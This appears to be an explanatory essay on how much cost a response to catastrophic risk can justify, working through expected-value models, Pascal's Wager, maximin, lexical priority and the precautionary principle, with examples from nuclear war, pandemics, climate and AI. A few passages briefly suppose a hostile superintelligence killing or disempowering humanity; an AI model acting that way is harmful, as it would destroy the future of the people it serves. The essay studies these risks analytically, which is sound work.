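# Certain extinction and lesser catastrophes: how much cost can a safety response justify?

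## What makes a catastrophe absolute, and how is a response to it weighed?

An absolute outcome is a catastrophe that is certain to happen if nobody acts and would destroy everything. Almost any response to one would seem justified, because doing nothing would leave nothing worth protecting. If the catastrophe is only probable, or would leave survivors, doing nothing has some value too, and a response must justify its costs compared with doing nothing and with the other options.

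The question arises with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides the method of comparison. Ethics addresses which losses count and how much, and economics addresses what people would give up to avoid them. Much of the disagreement is over the word "absolute", which combines two properties that can occur separately.

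### Certain or probable, total or partial

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. His later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), keeps all three but renames intensity "severity". Scope and severity together determine how total a loss would be, regardless of how likely it is.

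According to Bostrom, the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that a nuclear war would come and that everyone would die in it. His certainty about the war, which has not happened, led him to want the United States to strike the Soviet Union first, according to Scientific American.

The first atomic explosion, in 1945, is an example of a risk of total loss rather than a certainty. Some people feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could yet be sure, and Bostrom counts the episode as a genuine risk because people have to decide on the evidence they have. In this debate, "probability" usually means the confidence a reasonable observer would have, given what anyone currently knows.

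A loss can also be certain but partial. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) give an example with two dates, today and some later time. Everyone knows that a catastrophe will strike at the later date unless society pays to avert it. The catastrophe would destroy a fixed fraction of consumption at that date, and people would go on living with what remains.

On most current estimates, nuclear war may never happen and would probably not kill everyone. Shulman and Thornley (2025), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years. They expect a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia to kill billions of people, mostly through famine. But Ord puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ends humanity's prospects at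 about 1 in 1,000.

Adding a single word can change which of these classes a claim belongs to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter and more capable than humans, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, agrees with the title's claim but would add "probably" before "dies", which makes the loss still total but no longer certain. Many AI researchers put the risk much lower. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

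### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

"Total" needs a more exact meaning, and extinction is the obvious candidate. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why "the human species dies out" is an inadequate definition. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. It also would not be a disaster in itself if humans evolved into another intelligent species, or left an uninhabitable Earth and lived well elsewhere. She settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

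Bostrom's standard definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. Greaves gives examples with survivors, such as a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery. She also considers defining existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and comes close to endorsing a refined version of that definition. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, also treats extinction as neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. For instance, a hostile AI might keep some humans alive, as people keep giant pandas, in a future that was otherwise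 almost worthless.

The U.S. Code limits "existential risk" to human extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm civilization, or set it back, at the global scale. Shulman and Thornley instead define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not civilization later recovers. A war could kill that many people and still not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt, even after many millennia.

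Immediate severity and permanent loss therefore need separate estimates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilization-scale disaster, separates the chance that the catastrophe happens from the chance, Q, that humanity then avoids every permanent loss under consideration. Multiplying the first figure by 1 − Q gives the chance of a catastrophe with an existential outcome. For nuclear war, Ord's two estimates are 5 percent for a full-scale war and 1 in 1,000 for an existential outcome. If existential outcomes come only from full-scale wars, these figures imply that about one such war in fifty would be existential.

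The same split helps in judging what fraction of value a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a one-in-ten chance of ending everything and otherwise destroys a fifth of the future's value. Its average loss is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 percent.

### Inaction and the costs of acting

That average is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Judging a response by expected value means comparing it with the inaction baseline, which is whatever would happen, good and bad, without the response. If a government bans a dangerous technology, the baseline includes both the accidents the technology would have caused and the diseases it would have cured.

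Bostrom wrote in 2002 that preventing existential catastrophes would take decisive action and a willingness to bear its "moral and economic" costs. The financial cost is the easiest to measure. Shulman and Thornley project that a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. They add that very cautious regulation might delay technology, so that people now alive miss cures and other goods that would have improved or extended their lives. Surveillance and central control take away liberty, sometimes permanently. A response can also be dangerous in itself, as von Neumann's first strike would have been, because it would have been an act of nuclear war.

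### The acceptable sacrifice

We can compare responding with doing nothing in a simple model. A future with neither catastrophe nor response is worth 1, and a future with nothing of value is worth 0. Without a response, the catastrophe has probability p and would destroy a fraction f of value. The response removes a fraction e of that probability and sacrifices a fraction d of value.

Under inaction, the future is worth 1 with probability 1 − p, and 1 − f with probability p. Its expected value is

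(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − f) = 1 − pf

The response lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to p(1 − e). If it cost nothing, it would raise expected value to 1 − pf(1 − e). But it takes a share d of whatever value there is, so acting is worth

(1 − d)(1 − pf(1 − e))

Acting is better than not acting as long as this exceeds 1 − pf. Setting the two equal and solving for d gives the break-even cost:

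acceptable sacrifice = pfe / (1 − pf(1 − e))

The top of the fraction is the expected loss that the response prevents. The bottom is the expected value of the future once the danger is lower, out of which the cost has to come. For a response that works perfectly, e = 1 and the acceptable sacrifice is simply pf, the expected loss under inaction. (With p and f both at 1, it is everything, however little the response helps.)

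In an ordinary case, there might be a 10 percent chance of extinction and a response that would halve it, so p = 0.1, f = 1 and e = 0.5. Inaction is worth 0.9, the response would be worth 0.95 if it required no sacrifice, and the acceptable sacrifice is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percent. A response that sacrificed 4 percent of value would bring the total to 0.912 and be worth having. At 7 percent the total would be 0.8835, which is worse than doing nothing. The limit is slightly above 5 percent because the sacrifice is a share of value that exists only if people survive. If they had to give up a fixed amount in advance, whether or not the catastrophe came, the limit would be exactly 5 percent of the original value.

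*Beyond Existential Risk* contains a case that fits the model closely. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments are considering a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5 percent at all future times. With p = 0.01 and f = e = 1, the acceptable sacrifice is 1 percent, and the world government would sacrifice five times that.

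The essay reaches its verdict slightly differently, by dividing an action's effect into two parts. The first is the change in the probability of existential catastrophe, here a gain of 0.01, and the second is the change in how good the future is if no such catastrophe occurs, here a loss of 0.05. The net effect is −0.04, which is also the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 in the model. The example challenges Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, under which altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. That rule would favour the world government, though Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb. Still, the example shows that judging a response requires weighing the size of the danger against the loss the response would cause.

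The acceptable sacrifice is the upper limit on what a response can cost. A response that costs less is better than inaction, but another response may be better still. This limit is close to what economists call willingness to pay, which Martin and Pindyck define as the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to achieve an objective. They also express the cost of averting a catastrophe as a permanent tax on consumption, so that cost and benefit can be compared directly. Jones uses two quantities similar to p and e. The first is the extinction risk if nobody spends anything on AI safety, which he sets at 1 percent in his baseline, and the second is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, which he sets at one half.

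### What the model assumes

However, a percentage of value can be a very different percentage of consumption. Suppose that in Martin and Pindyck's two-date example, a single catastrophe would halve consumption at the later date. That is a quarter of all consumption, so if value were just consumption, people should give up at most a quarter to prevent it. Martin and Pindyck get a limit of a third, because they assume that a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

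The gap between consumption lost and value lost can be much wider. Growiec and Prettner calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that a planner would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. In the model used here, the acceptable sacrifice for the same risk is 10 percent of value. Both can be right if people are so prosperous that losing most of their consumption would make their lives only a tenth less valuable.

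The derivation also rests on three assumptions, each of which later sections relax. The first is that value is finite, because the fractions would be meaningless if the future's value were infinite. The second is that the cost is a fixed share of all value, now and for as long as the future lasts. The third is that the response creates no new catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cost is a share of the future's value. Because everything is a share, the size of the future cancels out, and the acceptable sacrifice is the same for a future of a trillion lives as for one of ten billion. Treating cost this way is reasonable for a permanent loss of liberty, which would affect everyone who ever lives, but much less reasonable for a one-time payment. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives, which would make a cut in existential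 risk of one millionth of a percentage point worth 100 million lives. $400 billion is a negligible share of the value of such a future, so almost any reduction in risk would justify spending it.

The same effect appears with delay. In "Astronomical Waste", quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on *Existential risk*, Bostrom estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Ten million years is 1 percent of a billion-year future, so this trade-off matches the model's arithmetic. For someone who counts only people now alive, even a century's delay would lose nearly all the technology's benefits.

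## Why does an absolute outcome seem to license any response?

A large enough danger can make the costs of a response look negligible, as the trade-off between delay and extinction shows. The philosopher Peter Singer finds this worrying, and in a 2021 Common Dreams column he credits Phil Torres with the point that a focus on extinction can provide "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve humanity's odds of survival.

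At least four arguments lead to the conclusion that an absolute outcome licenses any response. One relies on certainty and another on infinite loss. A third gives survival priority over other goals, and a fourth relies on the enormous but finite value of the future. They need separate treatment because an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

### When doing nothing leaves nothing

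Suppose the catastrophe is certain and would destroy everything, so p and f in the model are both 1. Inaction then has an expected value of zero. A response that removes a fraction e of the danger and sacrifices a fraction d of value has an expected value of (1 − d) × e, which is above zero whenever e is above 0 and d is below 1. A measure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working would therefore be worth taking even if it used up 99.9 percent of everything people value, because its expected value would be 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth.

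What people give up for a precaution normally matters because the catastrophe might not have happened anyway, and they would then have given it up for nothing. If the catastrophe is certain without the precaution, that possibility is ruled out.

The conclusion weakens quickly away from this limit, especially for measures that are unlikely to work. If the chance of total loss is 99 percent, halving it still justifies sacrificing 98 percent of value. But removing only a hundredth of the risk justifies sacrificing about 50 percent, and removing a thousandth justifies about 9 percent. The same figures apply to a certain loss of 99 percent of value, because the formula depends only on p multiplied by f.

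Economists have studied similar reasoning in individuals facing death. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call it the "dead-anyway" effect. People who will probably die soon give up little by spending their money, because they probably won't live to use it. A patient with a fatal disease may therefore rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

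Their worked example shows the size of the effect. Wealth w has a utility of ln w if a person dies and 10 + 5 ln w if the person survives. Someone who has 50 units of wealth and faces certain death would pay about 84 percent of it for a 10 percent chance of survival. Someone with the same wealth and a 10 percent risk of death would pay only about 40 percent to remove that risk, although the gain in the chance of survival is the same. The person facing certain death keeps 16 percent because money still has some value after death, for instance to heirs, but extinction would leave no heirs.

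Pratt and Zeckhauser do not think that governments should spend public money as a dying patient would, because the money comes from everyone and most taxpayers are not about to die. That reason for restraint disappears if the whole population faces certain death, since every taxpayer is then in the patient's position. Breyer and Felder point out in *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) that the original explanation of the dead-anyway effect assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance, which would let them shift wealth between life and death. Such markets could not help with extinction, because no insurer or heir would survive to collect.

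The argument from certainty also assumes that nothing is worse than the catastrophe. Suppose a desperate measure has a 1 percent chance of saving everything and a 2 percent chance of causing permanent misery that is as bad as the saved future would be good. If extinction has a value of 0 and the saved future has a value of 1, the measure's expected value is 0.01 − 0.02, or −0.01, so doing nothing is better.

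The other premise is that the time left before the catastrophe has no value. Suppose that the remaining years contain 1 percent of the value of a full future. A response that removed all the value from those years, for a one-in-200 chance of saving the rest, would be worth about 0.5 percent of a full future, while inaction would be worth 1 percent. Pratt and Zeckhauser avoid this problem by assuming that treatment costs only money and causes no pain. Real patients sometimes refuse a painful treatment with little chance of success so that they can enjoy the time they have.

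Even if we grant both premises, the argument shows only that a response is better than doing nothing. If two responses are equally likely to work, the one that sacrifices less is still better.

### Infinite loss

Another argument relies on infinite stakes instead of certainty. It comes from the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should bet on God's existence even though they cannot prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* distinguishes several arguments in his notes. In the simplest, someone who bets on God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing otherwise, so the bet can never turn out worse than the alternative. Given the two premises above, the argument for responding to certain doom has the same structure.

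Pascal then imagines an opponent who replies, "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life requires sacrifices, and if God does not exist, the believer makes them for nothing. The same objection applies to a response to an uncertain catastrophe, which may burden a world that would have been fine without it.

His answer is the argument that philosophers now call Pascal's Wager. In its modern form it begins with a table of values, in which a, b and c can be any finite numbers:

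| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | a |
| Bet against God | b | c |

The other premises are that the probability of God's existence is above zero and that a rational person maximises expected value. If the probability is r, betting on God is worth r × ∞ + (1 − r) × a. This total is infinite, because infinity stays infinite when it is multiplied by a positive number or added to a finite one. Betting against God is worth rb + (1 − r)c, which is finite. The bet on God is therefore better however small r is and however much a person gives up for a religious life, provided the loss is finite. Pascal concludes that "you must give all".

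Jonathan Schell applied the same reasoning to nuclear war in *The fate of the Earth* (1982). He accepted that a nuclear war might not cause extinction, but argued that the stake was "humanly speaking, infinite" and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He saw a great scientific difference between possible and certain extinction but no moral difference, so he concluded that people had to deal with nuclear weapons as though they knew that using them would end the species.

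Schell considers extinction a limitless loss because it includes all future generations. He compares two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million, whose descendants might repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so humanity ends without anyone dying early. Only the second prevents all future generations. His argument therefore requires the loss to be total, but not certain.

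The argument also needs the response to eliminate the danger. If a response cuts the risk of an infinite loss from 10 percent to 9 percent, the expected loss is infinite before and after. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that Pascal's Wager has a similar problem, because tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God has the same infinite expected value as betting on God.

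### Ruin and repeated exposure

A more recent version of the argument concerns ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that society should treat risks of ruin differently from all others. Under their precautionary principle, anyone who proposes an action that might severely harm everyone must first show with near-certainty that it is safe.

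The paper's summary table gives "nuanced cost-benefit" as the response to "localized harm" and "avoid at all costs" as the response to "systemic ruin". Local harms are recoverable and have independent causes, so a mistake in one place stays there, whereas ruin is irreversible and can spread through an interconnected system.

Taleb and colleagues give two main reasons for avoiding ruin whatever it takes. First, they measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so destruction that lasts forever does infinite harm. Second, they argue that destroying everything is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth. In their view, harm grows without limit as destruction approaches 100 percent, because there is less and less chance of a future.

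Losing everything is plausibly much worse than ten losses of a tenth, since survivors of a partial loss can rebuild. But the harm could be a million times worse and still be finite. Measuring harm by its duration does not separate total losses from partial ones either, because if permanence alone made a harm infinite, a permanent loss of 1 percent would also be an infinite harm.

Their other reason does not involve infinity at all. Even a tiny risk of ruin becomes a near-certainty if people take it often enough. With a 1-in-10,000 risk each time, the chance of ruin after n independent exposures is

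1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If each exposure carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is about 10 percent after 1,000 exposures, 63 percent after 10,000 and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

That conclusion does not follow for a single exposure, where the chance of ruin is still 1 in 10,000. In the model, avoiding one such risk of total loss justifies sacrificing 0.01 percent of value, while avoiding all 10,000 justifies sacrificing about 63 percent if nearly all the value lies beyond the last of them. The argument also assumes that the risk per exposure does not shrink quickly. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total risk would stay below 2 in 10,000 however long the series lasted.

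Taleb and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if taking a small risk once is reasonable, taking another will seem just as reasonable. This is a good reason to judge a whole policy instead of its separate steps. For example, a nuclear standoff with a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year has about a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster within a century. A society could respond by limiting the total risk it accepts, without treating every small risk as certain disaster.

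They also apply their principle narrowly. It covers genetically modified crops, because these could spread uncontrollably and affect food supplies everywhere, but not small-scale nuclear energy, because an accident would do local damage and experts understand the risks well. They consider some natural risks practically zero, since life has survived billions of years of natural variation. In most of these cases, "avoid at all costs" means refusing to introduce a new danger. The principle is harder to apply when the danger already exists and the response might also cause ruin.

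### Rules that put survival first

Some decision rules reach a similar conclusion without assigning any value to extinction. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses its use when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B because a slap on the wrist is less bad than being shot.

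Maximin ignores probabilities even when people know them. If option A were almost certain to pay $100, maximin would still reject it, though many people might reasonably choose it. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for special situations, such as when the chooser cares little for gains above a guaranteed minimum. Sunstein notes that some people think AI creates a risk of extinction whose probability can't be known, and that maximin might then seem to justify strong precautions.

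But maximin supports a response only if the response rules out the worst case. If an expensive safety programme makes extinction less likely but still possible, the worst outcome is extinction whether or not people pay for the programme. If the cost counts at all, paying and dying anyway is slightly worse than dying without having paid. Someone following maximin would therefore reject a programme that cut the risk from 50 percent to 1 percent, but accept almost any sacrifice that cut it to zero.

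Lexical priority for survival avoids this problem. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its position only among words with the same first letter. Under this rule, the option with the lowest chance of extinction is always best, and other considerations only break ties. Suppose one policy leaves a 1 percent risk of extinction, and another cuts the risk to 0.999 percent but destroys half the value of the future. Lexical priority favors the second policy, although its expected value is about 0.495, compared with 0.99 for the first, if the full future is worth 1 and extinction 0.

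Under lexical priority, as with an infinite loss, no finite benefit can compensate for a higher risk of extinction. But lexical priority can also rank a 9 percent risk as better than a 10 percent risk, which is impossible if extinction is an infinite loss, because both expected losses are then infinite. Of all the arguments, it comes closest to licensing any response to an uncertain catastrophe, since it justifies any cost for any reduction in risk.

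Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, identifies a logical problem with one rule of this kind, from the philosopher Martin Peterson. The rule requires people to choose the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and to treat two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to have one. Stewart proves that this conflicts with another plausible condition, that an act becomes better if a better outcome becomes more likely in place of a worse one. If two policies carry the same risk of extinction, but one gives survivors a better chance of prosperity instead of poverty, that policy is better under this condition, yet Peterson's rule treats the two as equal.

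Lexical priority avoids this conflict because it lets the survivors' prosperity break the tie. Stewart also extends a second result of Peterson's, about a version with no rule for ties. The conflict there involves an Archimedean condition, which roughly requires that people can trade changes in the chance of the fatal outcome against changes in other outcomes. Anyone who gives survival absolute priority already denies this, so the result shows what they must reject but doesn't refute the rule.

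The rule also needs a sharp line between fatal outcomes and all others. If only extinction counts as fatal, the smallest reduction in extinction risk takes priority over preventing a war that would kill 5 billion people.

### A vast but finite loss

A finite stake can outweigh everything else if it is large enough. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal was addressing a finite number of people, so there must be a lowest nonzero probability that any of them assigned to God's existence. A large enough finite reward would persuade even the person who assigned that probability. If it were one in a trillion, the reward would have to be more than about a trillion times what that person would give up by wagering on God.

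The case for preventing extinction can work in the same way. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would lose the potential for more than 10 trillion lives. This seems to mean that people who want to create as many good lives as possible should develop technology as quickly as they can.

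Bostrom draws the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades, so delay would lose only a tiny part of the future that extinction would lose. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just one in 100 million. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being.

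Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living and that their value adds up, so one person's happiness counts just as much when many others are happy. He also assumes that a life does not matter less because it comes later, though he thinks the conclusion could still hold with some discounting of the future.

The argument is much weaker on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of about 6 billion people, or 240 billion years of life. He considered this a huge disaster but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. The stakes would be higher if people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology,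 but they would then also have a reason to want that technology soon, before they died of old age.

Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that the Earth alone could support enough future lives to make even a tiny cut in existential risk worthwhile, so the case doesn't depend on space settlement. It also presents the maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

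Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, follows from expected value if a future after an existential catastrophe is worth about zero and all OK futures are worth about the same amount, V. The expected value of the future is then the probability of an OK outcome multiplied by V. If nothing people do can change V, the only way to improve the future is to raise that probability. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues against maxipok, calls the assumption that futures fall into these two groups whatever people do "Dichotomy".

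Under that assumption, enormous losses to people now alive barely count, because the present is a small part of the whole. The argument can therefore justify decades of delay or very high spending for a small reduction in risk. It cannot justify a response that permanently lowers the value of the future by more than it protects, because that loss would also affect the whole future.

### Which arguments need certainty or totality

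Only the first argument needs the catastrophe to be both certain and total. The others rely on different premises, and some can apply to disasters that leave survivors.

| Argument | Must the catastrophe be certain? | Must the loss be total? | What would it justify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left to lose | Yes | Yes | Any sacrifice, for any chance of success |
| Infinite loss | No | Yes for Schell, but permanent harm is enough for Taleb and colleagues | Any finite cost, if the response eliminates the danger |
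| Repeated exposure | No, but the risk must keep recurring | No, but it must be irreversible | A large sacrifice to end the series, but a small one to avoid a single exposure |
| Maximin | No | No | Any cost that is not as bad as the worst case, if the response rules that case out |
| Lexical priority | No | Only if the rule counts nothing short of extinction as fatal | Any cost, for any reduction in risk |
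| Vast but finite loss | No | No, but it must permanently destroy most of the future's value | Any cost that is small compared with the expected gain |

Showing that a catastrophe is merely probable therefore answers only the first argument. Showing that survivors would rebuild does more, because it also removes the permanent loss that Schell and Bostrom rely on. But it does not affect maximin, which would apply just as well to a disaster that killed half of humanity, if that were the worst possible outcome.

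## Does an absolute outcome really license any response?

A stake large enough to outweigh every cost may also outweigh the differences between responses, so that the reasoning gives no grounds for choosing a good response over a terrible one. This is the main formal objection to the claim that preventing extinction justifies any response. The moral objection is that some acts are impermissible even to prevent extinction, whatever the expected value.

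### When every act is infinitely good

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants all of Pascal's premises and shows that the conclusion still does not follow. His first example is the coin toss mentioned earlier. Letting a fair coin decide whether to bet on God has an expected value of

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞

Betting on God only if a die lands on six also has infinite expected value, as does betting only if a particular lottery ticket wins. Hájek points out that whatever people do, there is some chance that they will end up betting on God, even if they ignore the question and go for a beer, or worship the devil. Every act therefore has infinite expected value, and there is no reason to prefer one to another.

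The same problem arises with catastrophes. Suppose that everyone will certainly die unless people act, and that they have the options below. The last column uses the model from the first section.

| Option | Chance of survival | Share of value sacrificed | Expected value if survival is worth ∞ | Expected value if a full future is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest programme | 60% | 10% | ∞ | 0.54 |
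| Harsh programme | 60% | 70% | ∞ | 0.18 |
| Extreme programme | 61% | 90% | ∞ | 0.061 |
| Coin toss between the modest programme and nothing | 30% | 10% if heads | ∞ | 0.27 |
| Nothing | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |

If survival has infinite value, the three programmes and the coin toss are all equally good. Only inaction is worse, because its chance of success is exactly zero. But many philosophers think that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. On that view inaction is just as good as the others, since the forecast might be wrong or people might still act later. Infinite stakes would then license any response, but no more than they license doing nothing.

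To fix this, the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed choosing the act most likely to win the prize when several have infinite expected value. Hájek and Jackson support the intuition behind this rule, that anyone who can have either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of something infinitely good should clearly take the 0.9. The rule can choose between responses, but here it favours the extreme programme, which sacrifices 90 percent of value, because it is one percentage point more likely to succeed than the modest one.

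Hájek's own repairs change the arithmetic instead. One uses the surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers and in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. If ω is an infinite surreal number, 0.6ω is less than 0.61ω, though both are larger than any ordinary number, so probabilities matter even when the stakes are infinite.

If the extreme programme requires only a finite sacrifice from people now alive, it is still the best option, because no finite loss can outweigh a gain of 0.01ω. But if it permanently removes 90 percent of the value of an infinitely valuable future, it is worth 0.061ω, compared with 0.54ω for the modest programme. So once the arithmetic can distinguish between infinite quantities, even an infinite stake does not justify a permanent loss on that scale.

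Pascal could not easily have accepted this repair. As Hájek and Jackson explain, he thought that salvation was the best thing possible and that adding to it would make no difference, whereas ω + 1 is greater than ω. The argument about extinction doesn't have this difficulty, because survival can go better or worse.

### When the remedy might also be catastrophic

An older objection to the Wager is that it considers only one God. The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and later critics imagined gods who reward sceptics and reject believers. If each of these gods has some chance of existing, belief and disbelief both have some chance of an infinite reward.

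The philosopher Neil Manson applied this "many-gods" objection to environmental policy in 2002. He targeted what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises his argument that the remedy could always possibly cause a catastrophe too.

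Jon Elster gives an example in *Pascal and decision theory* (2003). Suppose that, on a plausible model of the atmosphere, global warming will wipe out humanity unless people drastically cut their use of fossil fuels. The cuts seem compulsory even if this outcome is unlikely, because no finite benefit of fossil fuels can outweigh extinction. But if there is also a plausible model of society in which the cuts cause a global economic collapse, followed by nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone, the same reasoning forbids the cuts.

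If the bare possibility of catastrophe is reason enough to reject an activity, it is also reason enough to reject every remedy. Limiting the catastrophe principle to remedies that could not cause a catastrophe would therefore leave it with nothing to recommend. Infinite values create a further problem. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes one standard treatment on which an option with some chance of infinite gain and some chance of infinite loss is incomparable with every other option. Cutting fossil fuels would then be neither better nor worse than burning more of them.

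Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, agrees that the reasoning gives no guidance if the loss is infinite, but defends it for losses that are enormous but finite. He has in mind the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of disastrous warming, of ten or twenty degrees, might dominate decisions about climate policy. With finite losses, probabilities matter again. Cutting emissions and increasing them could each leave humanity permanently impoverished, but Rendall argues that increasing them is much more likely to do so, because scientists understand how greenhouse gases cause warming and have good evidence for it.

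He illustrates his defence with a fire insurance example adapted from Weitzman. A homeowner has two advisers. One puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 a year and the other puts it at 1 in 1,000, and the homeowner is 60 percent confident that the more optimistic adviser is right. The overall chance is then 0.046 percent, so a policy worth $500,000 after a fire has an expected benefit of $230 a year. It is worth buying for $200, even though the optimistic adviser is probably right, but not for $300. Pascalian reasoning about finite losses can therefore justify acting on an unlikely theory, but only up to a certain cost.

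Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, also replaces infinity with a finite number. He imagines an urn that holds a million marbles, of which one is white and the rest are black. One lottery ticket wins if the next marble is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have the same infinite expected value, but choosing the one that needs a white marble would be absurd. Duncan therefore gives salvation an arbitrarily large finite value, H. Christian belief is then a better bet than non-belief when

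p − s > c / H

Here p is the probability of a god who saves Christians, s is the probability of a god who saves sceptics, and c is the net worldly cost of believing. Because H is so large, c / H is almost zero, and the choice depends on whether p is greater than s.

This defeats what Duncan calls the "ambitious" many-gods objection, that any chance at all of a sceptic-saving god undermines the Wager. He replaces it with a "modest" objection, that nobody has good enough evidence to judge p greater than s.

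For a catastrophe, p becomes the probability that a response prevents disaster and s the probability that it causes one. If the future is valuable enough, the response's ordinary costs hardly matter, but if we are wrong about which probability is larger, the response could make disaster more likely. The modest objection is therefore weak against cutting emissions, where there is good evidence about which course is more dangerous, and much stronger against responses to speculative dangers.

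Rendall discusses a speculative danger of this kind, adapted from Elster. Television broadcasts might attract aliens, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. The question is whether broadcasting should stop if destruction seems very slightly more likely than rescue. Rendall finds this absurd at first but refuses to dismiss it. Before the first atomic test, after all, it was reasonable to consider a chance of about three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

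A post on the blog Reflective Altruism about the many-gods objection and similar arguments points out that people can almost always think of more unlikely claims with high stakes. It concludes that anyone who gives a strange claim a significant probability should support it with extensive argument. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, observes that safety engineers at nuclear power plants cannot indulge in invented what-ifs as philosophers do. But Turner and Hartzell note that a precautionary principle with a high standard of evidence would not apply to scientifically uncertain cases, the ones people wanted it for.

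### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Replacing infinity with a huge finite number leads to another problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. On a fanatical view, a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any certain benefit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that for any finite value v and any probability p above zero, there is some larger value V such that a probability p of V is better than v for sure.

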